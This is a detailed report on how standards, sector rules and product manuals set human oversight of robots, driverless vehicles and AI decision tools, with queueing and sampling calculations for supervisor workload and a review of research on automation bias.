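ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Part 1 deals with the robot as sold and Part 2 with the finished installation, such as a welding arm with its fence, conveyor and sensors. In automatic mode, the safeguards protect people, and nobody has to watch. In manual mode, when a technician stands near the arm to program it, the arm normally moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the technician lets go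 or squeezes hard in a panic, so the switch determines who oversees the arm, how they do it and what happens by default.

The committee expresses most other time requirements as distances. ISO 13855, a related standard on placing safeguards, generally uses an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for a person. If a sensor and an arm together take half a second to detect someone and stop, that person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensor must trigger at least that far from the danger, plus some allowances. The robot's manufacturer must supply the stopping times and distances in its information for use. The company that builds the installation uses them to place the safeguards, then writes instructions for the employer.

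Here the manual gives a measured figure that another company depends on. The standard sets no maximum number of robot arms for the engineer who watches forty of them from another city, and no time limit for answering a fault message.

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks. It distinguishes automatic, manual and maintenance modes and requires a truck in automatic mode to detect a person in its path and stop in time. The tests use a cylinder 200 millimetres across and 600 millimetres long, laid on the floor to represent a body, and another 70 millimetres across and 400 millimetres high, stood upright to represent a leg. An inspector can put either cylinder in the aisle and see whether the truck hits it.

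The standard also divides the site into zones. Where the aisle leaves at least half a metre of free space beside the truck, the ordinary rules apply. Where a person could get trapped between the truck and a rack, the truck needs extra precautions, such as a lower speed. Much of this depends on the employer, who has to keep the aisles clear and the markings visible. The employer learns what to do from the manufacturer's instructions. Stacking pallets in the free space makes the system less safe, even if the trucks themselves haven't changed.

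ISO 3691-4 helps the supervisor of twelve trucks only indirectly, by requiring each truck to protect pedestrians itself. The 2023 edition, published in the same year as the Machinery Regulation, gives no method for deciding how many trucks a remote supervisor can handle. Until a committee writes one, the manufacturer has to decide what "a complete and accurate view" of twelve trucks requires under section 3.2.4 of the regulation.

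### Four sectors with more exact rules

Some sector rules specify when a person must act or what happens if nobody does. The table compares them, with two rows each for automated driving and platform work.

| Rule | Trigger | Person | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 157, automated lane keeping | The car demands that the driver take over | The driver, in the driver's seat | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car brings itself to a stop |
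| German Road Traffic Act, driverless vehicles | The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, signals a need to deactivate it, or has put itself in a safe state | A "technical supervisor", who may be remote | Without undue delay for deactivation and for contacting passengers | The vehicle puts itself in a minimal-risk state, or stays in it |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/947, drones in the "open" category | Any flight | The remote pilot, sometimes with an observer | Continuous watching; end the flight if it becomes a risk | Not set there; product rules cover a lost radio link for many classes |
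| Directive (EU) 2024/2831, platform work: evaluation | The calendar | The platform, with workers' representatives | At least every two years | The platform is in breach |
| The same Directive: review of a decision | A worker asks for a review | The platform | Written reply within two weeks | The decision stands for the time being |
| Draft Annex 22, AI in medicine manufacture | An output that supports a human decision, where the company has tested the model less | A trained operator whose performance the company monitors | None | Depends on the company's procedure |

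UN Regulation No 157 lets a car drive itself on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system nears its limits, it issues a transition demand, which signals the driver to take over and must become more insistent within four seconds. The car may begin its emergency stop only after ten seconds, unless it has a severe fault. For a planned handover at a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, that means more than 500 metres before the exit, because the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at a moderate deceleration of four metres per second squared.

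The Regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it issues a warning, and if the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds, it demands a handover. A manufacturer of driverless forklifts could use a similar check to detect when the supervisor is absent.

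German law allows driverless vehicles on public roads in approved operating areas. Their technical supervisor does not steer. If a vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre. It stays stopped until the supervisor has assessed the data and approved the manoeuvre as safe for traffic. The law does not state how many seconds the supervisor has to decide, because passengers in a stationary vehicle can usually wait. It also does not cap the number of vehicles per supervisor. It does require the operator to check the vehicle before each day's service and inspect it fully every 90 days, following the manufacturer's operating manual.

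The drone rules are the strictest about requiring the operator to watch the system. In the open category, which covers low-risk flights, the pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight and scan the surrounding airspace throughout the flight. An observer standing beside the pilot can help when the pilot looks at a screen. The pilot must also be able to keep control of the drone, so a drone that allows no intervention cannot fly in this category. The pilot also has to follow the manufacturer's instructions and limits, so even these rules rely on the manual.

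The Directive on platform work covers software that assigns, evaluates and suspends couriers, drivers and other people who work through an app. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must evaluate every two years how automated decisions affect workers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so this oversight comes before the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply, during which a suspended courier may be unable to earn. If the platform finds that it infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

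The Directive also requires platforms to have enough staff for oversight and protects those staff from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the software. The AI Act does not expressly give the same protection to a recruiter who overrules a hiring program.

Draft Annex 22 would add AI to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, explains that under the draft a company may test its model less if an operator reviews the outputs, but must then train the operator, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the operator may have to check every output. The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure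 how well its current staff perform first. The draft suggests that a model could mark low-confidence results as "undecided" so that the operator knows where to look.

Bhandari describes a client whose tool classified manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated no problem at one packaging site as high-risk. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and gave low scores to problems described without words such as "sterile". The periodic review caught an error that the team had missed when approving every output. A deadline for each approval would not have helped, because the approvers could not see the pattern in a single case.

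### Why exact rules are possible in some sectors, and what they cost

Transport and medicine regulators know the task, such as driving on a motorway, and the hazard. They can often measure the hazard too, as with a car that covers 36 metres per second. They also had long experience before they dealt with AI. Vehicle authorities approved brakes, aviation authorities licensed pilots, and medicine inspectors checked manual inspections. UN Regulation No 157 can specify ten seconds because it covers one kind of car on one kind of road, with a person already at the controls.

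Platform work fits this description less well. Labour inspectors know disputes over dismissal, but automated account suspension is fairly new to them, and the Directive covers work as different as food delivery and translation. Its deadlines resemble those of a complaints procedure, which a legislature can set without knowing how the software works. A legislature could likewise require an answer to a rejected job applicant within two weeks without research into how long a recruiter can concentrate, though this would not prevent wrong rejections.

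Exact rules also become outdated quickly. When UN Regulation No 157 took effect in January 2021, it allowed automated driving only up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment that took effect two years later raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed automated lane changes. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one.

Draft Annex 22 may be out of date in some respects before it applies. It covers models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input, and it advises against generative AI in critical applications. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of 2026, but it was still a draft in early November. Excluding generative AI is defensible while nobody knows how to review it reliably, but it means the most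 detailed oversight rules will not cover the systems that many companies now want to use.

The other drawback is that each rule applies only within its sector. A courier whose app account is suspended can demand a written answer within two weeks, but a warehouse employee whose shifts are cut by similar software cannot use that Directive, because the employee does not work through a platform. The supervisor with twelve forklifts does much the same job as a German technical supervisor, including releasing a stopped vehicle remotely, but the Road Traffic Act does not cover the forklifts because they never leave the building.

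## How a manual can set timing and method, with two worked examples

The sector rules with exact deadlines do not cover the forklift trucks or the hiring program, so the makers of these products would have to work out the figures themselves. They would need little more than a stopwatch and basic math, but robot makers don't seem to publish such figures often, at least for supervision.

### What four makers tell their customers

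In March 2026, Husqvarna published a manual for two robotic lawnmowers, the Automower 305E and 310E NERA. OMRON's *MD-series Platform User's Manual* covers two mobile robots for factories and warehouses. *Train users* is the chapter on staff in the manual for the MiR250, a mobile robot from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). AgXeed sells a driverless farm vehicle called the AgBot and answers questions about it on its website, including *Does the AgBot need supervision or not?* and *In which conditions does the connection work well?*, which deals with lost signals.

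Four makers are a small sample. They all sell self-driving machines, so their instructions don't show what providers of medical or hiring software write.

| Machine | Who supervises | How often | How fast a person must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husqvarna mower | Somebody must supervise children and animals | "At all times" while it mows | "Immediately", if a person or animal is in the way | Not in the safety instructions |
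| OMRON robot | A person must enable the motors at start-up; the safety pages give nobody the task of watching afterwards | No interval in the safety pages | No time limit in the safety pages | Laser scanners stop the robot if something comes too close |
| MiR robot | None of the four types of user has this as a standing task | No interval in the chapter on staff | No time limit there either | The robot brakes for a person and drives on when the way is clear |
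| AgXeed farm vehicle | Nobody, once the vehicle is safely in the field | Does not arise | Does not arise | The vehicle stops its task if it loses the mobile connection for longer than a buffer of up to 20 minutes |

Husqvarna's wording is the strictest in the table and the hardest to follow. If a toddler walks towards the mower, somebody has to stop it immediately, so somebody has to be in the garden. Yet owners can control the mower over Wi-Fi from anywhere, including places where they cannot see the toddler, and Husqvarna recommends running it when there is no activity on the lawn. These instructions are consistent if somebody has to watch only when children or animals are in the garden, which is probably how most parents would read them. The safety instructions make the operator responsible for accidents, but they do not specify whether an owner may leave the mower running behind an unlocked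 gate, or how often to check on it.

OMRON's manual has sections on inspection and cleaning intervals, and it requires emergency stop buttons within 600 millimetres of personnel. OMRON relies on the customer to deal with the dangers of a particular site. The customer must assess the risks, train everyone who works near the robot, and put up physical barriers where somebody could get hurt.

MiR does much the same. In *Intended use*, it warns that the guidelines in the manual "will not provide adequate risk reduction" and that the customer needs a complete risk assessment. MiR offers a separate guide to that assessment, with use cases and a template, but readers have to sign in to open it, so a warehouse worker who wants to know why nobody watches the robots at night may have trouble getting it.

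OMRON and MiR have a partial defence, because they sell these robots as "partly completed machinery". The Machinery Regulation, as consolidated on EUR-Lex, uses this term for an assembly that cannot yet perform a specific application by itself. Another company adds a conveyor or a lifting frame, declares that the finished machine meets the legal requirements, and supplies instructions for it, which could include a rule on supervision. However, that company probably knows less than OMRON or MiR about how often the robot gets stuck.

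Of the four, only AgXeed gives a time for a default, but the 20 minutes apply when the signal is lost, not when the farmer has stopped looking. If the farmer's alerts use the same connection, the vehicle could work for 20 minutes without being able to alert anyone. From January 2027, that would be hard to reconcile with the rule that an autonomous machine must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive. When customers ask whether they may leave the vehicle unsupervised, AgXeed refers them to the operator manual.

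### How long a truck waits for its supervisor

Suppose one supervisor oversees twelve trucks in a warehouse. Each truck raises two alerts an hour, for instance because a pallet blocks the aisle, and the supervisor needs 90 seconds on average to deal with each alert. The trucks then raise 24 alerts an hour, which take 36 minutes to handle, so the supervisor is busy 60% of the time. A manufacturer would have to replace these assumed figures with its own measurements.

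An alert may still arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another one, and a third may follow. The simplest formula from queueing theory gives *W*, the average time before the supervisor turns to a new alert. It uses the average handling time *S*, the number of alerts per second *λ*, and the share of time the supervisor is busy, *ρ* = *λS*.

1. A new alert has to wait for all the alerts ahead of it. If there are *L* of them on average and each needs another *S* seconds, then *W* = *LS*. (The simplest model assumes this even for the alert that the supervisor has already started on.)
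2. Each alert stays in the system for *W* + *S* seconds. The average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, a result called Little's law, so *L* = *λ*(*W* + *S*).
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *S*), and therefore *W* = *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*).

For twelve trucks, this is 0.6 × 90 / 0.4, or 135 seconds. The same model also gives the share of alerts that wait longer than any chosen time:

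| Trucks | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes | Distance at 1.5 m/s during the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 39 seconds | 0.3% | 58 metres |
| 12 | 60% | 135 seconds | 4% | about 200 metres |
| 15 | 75% | 270 seconds | 14% | about 400 metres |
| 18 | 90% | 810 seconds | 46% | about 1,200 metres |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | | |

Going from 12 trucks to 18 is a 50% increase, but it makes the wait six times as long. An employer who tries 12 trucks and finds the supervisor idle for 40% of the shift could easily assume that 18 will be fine.

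The last column confirms that collision avoidance has to be automatic. OMRON does not let customers set its robots' emergency braking below 1.3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second stops within about 0.9 metres of braking, but it would travel 200 metres before the average alert reached a human.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that one person answers them in order, and that handling times vary widely around the average. If every alert took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait would be half as long.

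It also ignores that a stopped truck cannot raise another alert. If each truck raises two alerts per hour of running time, accounting for this shortens the average wait to about 80 seconds for 12 trucks and 190 seconds for 18. The 18-truck fleet then looks much less alarming, but on average 2.4 of its trucks are waiting or being fixed from the screen. The employer still has 15.6 trucks working, compared with 11 in the smaller fleet, so it has a commercial reason to accept the longer waits.

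Other simplifications make the result too optimistic. A Wi-Fi failure can stop all 12 trucks at once, and the last of them would wait more than 16 minutes, even if the network came back immediately. The supervisor may also work more slowly late in a shift, and a small increase in handling time matters a lot when the load is high. With 18 trucks, an average of 100 seconds instead of 90 would take the load to 100%.

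### How many robots one person can manage

Researchers on human-robot interaction call their measure of this limit "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drones, describes it as an estimate of the maximum number of drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone stays active divided by the time each interaction takes. Each truck in the example needs attention for 90 seconds every 30 minutes, so the fan-out is 20. At exactly 20 trucks, the waiting time in the table grows without limit, so a manufacturer that gave the fan-out as the recommended fleet size in its manual would be recommending permanent overload.

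*Reverse to Advance* (2026) calculates load the same way for robots that learn to handle objects. In a test with one robot, moving a test tube took 42 seconds of human intervention in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would keep one person busy about 31% of the time, and ten working on the easiest of the four tasks only 8.5%. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts come at once or how long they wait. It suggests queuing alerts and pausing only the robot that needs help. The study did not test ten robots together, so the percentages are projections.

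In practice, people can be overloaded well before they reach the fan-out. *GURU* (2026) recounts field studies by Adams and colleagues, part of an American military programme, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisors managed it, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. American civil aviation rules, by contrast, allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

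Having too little to do may also be a problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles past road works. The operators were more satisfied when handling two requests at once than one. The researchers concluded that the limit depends largely on how long a vehicle can be left alone, and on how many missed requests are acceptable or can be passed to someone else.

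The last point matters for the manual because a limit stated only as trucks per person doesn't show the benefit of sharing a queue. If two supervisors have 12 trucks each, the average wait is 135 seconds. If they share a single queue of alerts from all 24 trucks, the average wait drops to about 51 seconds, because neither supervisor is idle while the other has alerts waiting.

*HELP* (2026) instead divides the work by task between two people, who supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots on site, resets them and flags any that are in trouble. A teleoperator wearing a virtual reality headset takes control of one flagged robot at a time. A warehouse could use this split where a supervisor at a screen cannot clear a fallen box. Under European law, the teleoperator would need a remote-control mode.

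*Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* uses a model developed at Harper Adams University in England to find the level of supervision that makes most economic sense for a farm. That level is substantially below 100%, the level the study says the EU and California require. The study's description does not fit the Machinery Regulation, which expressly allows "non permanent" surveillance. The economically optimal level may also be too low to protect someone walking across the field.

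### A specimen clause for the trucks

A manufacturer could turn these results into a short clause in the manual:

> One trained supervisor may supervise at most 12 trucks and must have no other task during that time. A truck that raises an alert stops and waits. The supervisor must open the alert within 10 minutes. The supervisor may stop the truck, but may restart it or move it to a safe position only with a live picture of the truck and its surroundings. If nobody opens the alert in time, the truck stays where it is and the system calls the deputy on the rota. Before leaving the screen, the supervisor must pass all open alerts to a trained replacement, who logs in by name. If nobody is logged in, all trucks move to a safe position and stop.

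The ten-minute deadline comes from the queueing model. A supervisor with 12 trucks receives 192 alerts in an eight-hour shift. About eight of them would wait longer than ten minutes and go to the deputy, who could probably handle that many alongside another job. With a five-minute deadline, the system would call the deputy about 30 times a shift.

The permitted orders follow section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation, except that the supervisor can still press stop when the camera picture fails. Under the last sentence of the clause, the supervisory function counts as active only while a person is logged in. The manufacturer could add a regular presence check to detect a supervisor who leaves without logging out.

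### Checking a sample of 300 outputs

Suppose the hiring program screens 300 applications a day and a proper review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, more than one recruiter's working day, while reviewing a random sample of 60 would take two hours.

Now suppose a software update causes the program to misread foreign diplomas, and this spoils 2% of its outputs, or about six a day. Each output the recruiter opens has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that all 60 are sound, so that she finishes her sample without seeing a single error, is 0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times:

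0.98^60 ≈ 0.30

She would miss the fault completely on about three days in ten. The formula slightly overstates this chance because it treats each check as a fresh draw. If exactly six of the day's 300 outputs are wrong and she never opens the same one twice, the chance of missing the fault is 26%. The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she overlooks three in ten, it gives about a 43% chance of finding nothing.

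To cut the chance of missing the fault from 30% to 5%, the recruiter would have to read 149 outputs, which takes about five hours. Waiting takes less of her time, since a fault that lasts three days has less than a 3% chance of being missed in all three samples. By then, however, it has affected about 18 applicants, and she has never opened roughly 14 of their applications. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to protect any particular person from a lasting fault, even though it is a good way to discover one.

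Choosing the right outputs to review can help more than reviewing a larger number. If 30 applications a day include a foreign diploma, the recruiter can read all of them in an hour, and her review will cover all six errors. This works only if the provider knows that foreign diplomas are a weak point and tells the employer. The random sample is still necessary for faults nobody has anticipated.

The manual also has to specify what happens when the recruiter finds an error. The obvious response is to hold the day's rejections and read the other 240 outputs, which takes another eight hours. If 2% of outputs are usually wrong, the recruiter will have to do this on 70% of days and will spend an average of 7.6 hours a day on review, so sampling would save the employer little time. If the usual error rate is 0.1%, the recruiter will have to do it on about 6% of days, and the average will be 2.5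 hours.

So a provider has to measure the program's normal error rate before it can recommend sampling. AESIA similarly advises in its guideline that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance should be.

A clause based on these figures might read:

> The program holds all rejections until a recruiter releases them. Every working day, a trained recruiter with authority to overrule the program spends about two minutes reviewing each of 60 outputs that the program selects at random. The recruiter must finish by 4 p.m. and may confirm, change or hold any output. If the recruiter finds an error, they hold all of that day's rejections until somebody has reviewed the remaining outputs. If nobody finishes the sample by 4 p.m., no rejections go out and the program alerts the head of recruitment. A recruiter who stops partway gives the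 replacement a list of the unread applications and a note on any doubtful ones.

If foreign diplomas are a known weakness, the provider could add every application that has one to the daily review. On average, six of the 30 would already be in the random sample, so reviewing the other 24 would take another 48 minutes.

A sample of 60 is better here than "20% of outputs", although the two are the same on an ordinary day of 300 applications. The chance of missing a fault depends mainly on how many outputs the recruiter reads and very little on the total. On a quiet day with 50 applications, 20% would mean reading ten, and the recruiter would have an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of outputs. On a busy day with 900, a sample of 60 would detect the fault about as often as on an ordinary day, but three times as many applicants would be affected. The provider might therefore set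 a minimum of 60 and require a larger sample on busy days.

### What only the employer knows

Neither clause can go unchanged into every copy of the manual. The limit of 12 trucks is based on two alerts per truck per hour, a rate that depends strongly on the building's layout. In a warehouse with narrow aisles and patchy Wi-Fi, each truck might raise four alerts an hour. Twelve trucks would then need 72 minutes of attention every hour, so no supervisor could keep up, even though the employer was following the manual exactly.

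The manufacturer can solve this by printing the calculation next to the limit:

Maximum number of trucks = 0.6 × 3,600 / (alerts per truck per hour × seconds per alert)

With two alerts an hour the answer is 12, with three it is eight, and with four it is six. The manufacturer would supply starting values from its test sites, and the employer would replace them with its own figures after two weeks of operation. The employer should also repeat the calculation when something changes. One possible trigger is a work shift in which alerts take up more than 70% of the supervisor's time. A 60% trigger would go off by chance on about half of all shifts, because 60% is the expected average for a full fleet.

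The layout also determines which alerts are urgent. A truck that stops in an empty aisle can wait ten minutes, but one that stops in front of a fire exit cannot. Only the employer can mark the fire exits on the map. If the system then puts alerts from trucks at those exits at the front of the queue, and such alerts are rare, they will wait 54 seconds on average while the supervisor finishes the current alert. If that is still too long, the employer has to keep trucks away from the exits.

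Staffing is harder to put into a formula. The truck clause relies on a deputy, but there may be nobody else in the building on the night shift. The trucks would still stop safely, but they would stay stopped until morning. The clause also forbids the supervisor from doing other tasks, which a small company might not be able to afford. If the supervisor spends a quarter of each hour on the telephone, 36 minutes of alerts have to fit into the remaining 45, and the load rises from 60% to 80%. Similarly, the provider of the hiring program can require two hours of reading a day, but it does not know that the only trained recruiter has interviews until three o'clock.

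A warehouse that runs around the clock in eight-hour shifts has three handovers a day, plus one at the start and end of each break. Twelve-hour shifts reduce the shift changes to two, but the supervisor has to concentrate for longer. The manufacturer can state what the outgoing supervisor must pass on, and perhaps a maximum time at the screen, while the employer decides who takes over and when.

OMRON and MiR are therefore right that a customer has to make its own risk assessment. But the customer cannot do this well without figures that the manufacturer can collect more easily, such as how often the robot signals for help and how long each problem takes to resolve. The most practical manual would probably contain the method, the manufacturer's measurements, and a one-page form with blanks for the number of trucks, the deputy's name and the handover times. The customer would fill in the form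 and keep it with the risk assessment. Since some customers will leave it blank, the manufacturer should also set a cautious limit that applies until the form is complete, for example six trucks per supervisor.

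## Whether oversight set by manuals works, and who answers when it fails

The recruiter can follow the manual's sample size and deadline and still miss a bad ranking. Most experiments on whether people notice such errors come from medicine, where surgery or an expert panel can later show who was right.

### Clinicians who knew the AI could be wrong

In one randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. They still made 290 errors with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) treats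 the result as proof that the AI Act's rule on awareness of automation bias can fail in the way its drafters feared.

The full results are more encouraging than that figure. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. Clinicians using the AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Some of the 132 errors may also be ordinary inconsistency, because clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 64 readings where the AI was wrong.

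In the experiment, however, warnings did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. A coloured bar on the screen repeated this warning for each scan. The AI still misled clinicians most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them. An employer therefore learns little by asking its overseers whether they feel alert.

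The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the software had been designed to hide the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77, while helpful corrections would have fallen only from 833 to 806, and total errors would have fallen by 8.6%. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the 16 scans using results from the same clinicians, so a new trial might show a smaller benefit.

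Wrong advice can do much more damage when people have learned to trust its source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
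|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The 45.5% in this table is unrelated to the same figure in the knee study.

Clinicians have also followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. This is stronger evidence that warnings don't work than the knee study, where the AI was usually right, so trusting it was mostly sensible.

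A common suggestion is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares participants' readings of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's decision and a heatmap. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. If a hiring program hid its score until the recruiter had given her own, she could therefore still change a correct answer to a wrong one. But there would be a record of the change, which the employer could use to find out how often this happens.

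### People who approve what AI agents do

An AI agent may ask its user for permission many times during a single task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. They also cite research showing that experienced software developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

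The longer-term problem is loss of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them competent. A recruiter who reads only 60 sampled applications a day for two years may become worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation between tasks, training in recognising fatigue, and work that preserves skills.

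Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show which of these remedies works. It does suggest that an agent's manual should limit the number of approvals as well as require them. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and only five of the actions are hard to reverse, its provider could block some kinds of action outright, allow the harmless ones without asking, and ask the user about the five.

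### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The supervisor of the twelve trucks has a different problem, because most of the time there is nothing to correct. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A rule to "supervise at all times" therefore requires attention that people can't sustain for a whole shift.

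Even when the signal is clear, people's response times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer when they had been busy with another task. Some might have responded faster in an emergency, but the spread shows why UN Regulation No 157 requires the car to stop by itself if the driver does not respond to the takeover request. Without that default, a deadline would protect people only when the problem developed slowly or the driver responded quickly.

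A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how little an instruction may achieve. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber, which had removed the second operator from its test cars some months earlier and rarely reviewed the recordings that could have shown what operators were doing.

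None of this research tested a checking interval or a fleet limit taken from a manual. It shows only that telling people to be careful often fails. Some clauses in a manual are warnings of this kind, but others change the job. A limit of twelve trucks reduces the supervisor's workload, and a program that holds rejections until somebody releases them keeps them from going out when nobody acts. The evidence gives more reason for confidence in clauses like these than in warnings, especially if the software enforces them.

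### Whether to rely on oversight at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to provide oversight that they mostly cannot. He reviewed evidence that people tend to defer to automated advice and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent this. He argues that oversight policies fail to help and also do harm. By assigning a human to catch mistakes, they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when the human misses one.

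Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but improved in tasks that involved creating something. Working together also tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and to increase it when it was not. If that pattern holds for oversight, a recruiter overseeing a hiring program could become less useful as the program improves.

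Sterz and colleagues reply that people have caught automated errors in some settings, and that researchers are learning how to help them do so. In one method, the machine produces a short list of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the list has one answer, the machine uses it, and otherwise a person picks from the list. This has made decisions more accurate in some tasks. The knee study is another exception to the average, because the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

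A test of oversight also has to measure the risk that the oversight is meant to reduce, which average accuracy can miss. A supervisor might lower a fleet's efficiency by stopping trucks unnecessarily and still be worthwhile if one stop prevents a death. A recruiter might raise average accuracy but miss every error that affects people with foreign diplomas.

Both sides want human overseers to make a difference. They disagree mainly about what should happen while nobody knows whether the oversight works. Green would not allow a public agency to use the algorithm until the agency had justified using it at all and provided evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public had then reviewed and approved those justifications. Sterz and colleagues would keep oversight as a safeguard and clarify what makes it effective, but they leave open how effective it must be in a given case.

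Green's demand for evidence would suit the hiring program well. Its provider could test whether recruiters find the errors, and only then put a sample size in the manual. His demand for public approval is harder to apply to a private employer. Even if the employer consulted its staff, rejected applicants would probably be left out.

### A good manual against the four conditions

The specimen clause for the hiring program is more specific than anything Article 14 requires. It holds all rejections until a recruiter has spent about two minutes on each of 60 random outputs and released the letters. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions reveal what it still lacks:

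| Condition | What the clause provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change or hold any output, and no letter leaves without her | Protection if a manager presses her to release the letters |
| Epistemic access | Time to read each sampled application | Evidence that two minutes is enough to recognise an error |
| Self-control | A workload of about two hours | Breaks, and protection from interruptions |
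| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly | A reason to want to find errors |

The last row shows the most serious problem. A single error delays all the day's rejections and creates eight more hours of reading. If the recruiter notices a doubtful case at half past three, she has a strong incentive to decide it is fine. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect when overseers must write a report each time they override a system. The employer could reduce the recruiter's incentive by giving the extra reading to somebody else, and by treating the discovery of an error as good work rather than the cause of a delay.

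She may also have conflicting roles. If her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies, every letter she holds back counts against her. The AI Act barely addresses this condition, because Article 26(2) does not cover what the overseer gains or loses by intervening.

### Checking whether oversight works

An auditor could check most of the table's middle column in an afternoon. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of possible checklist items, including whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. The clinicians in the knee study would have passed the first check. An auditor could also add items without limit, such as the overseer's skills and the length of the shift.

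The alternative is to put overseers to work on the system for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This requires experts in designing such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled when to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two methods by running a trial where the checklist gives no clear answer. It also warns that without concrete standards, a company can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. An employer can avoid this by writing down the pass mark before the test.

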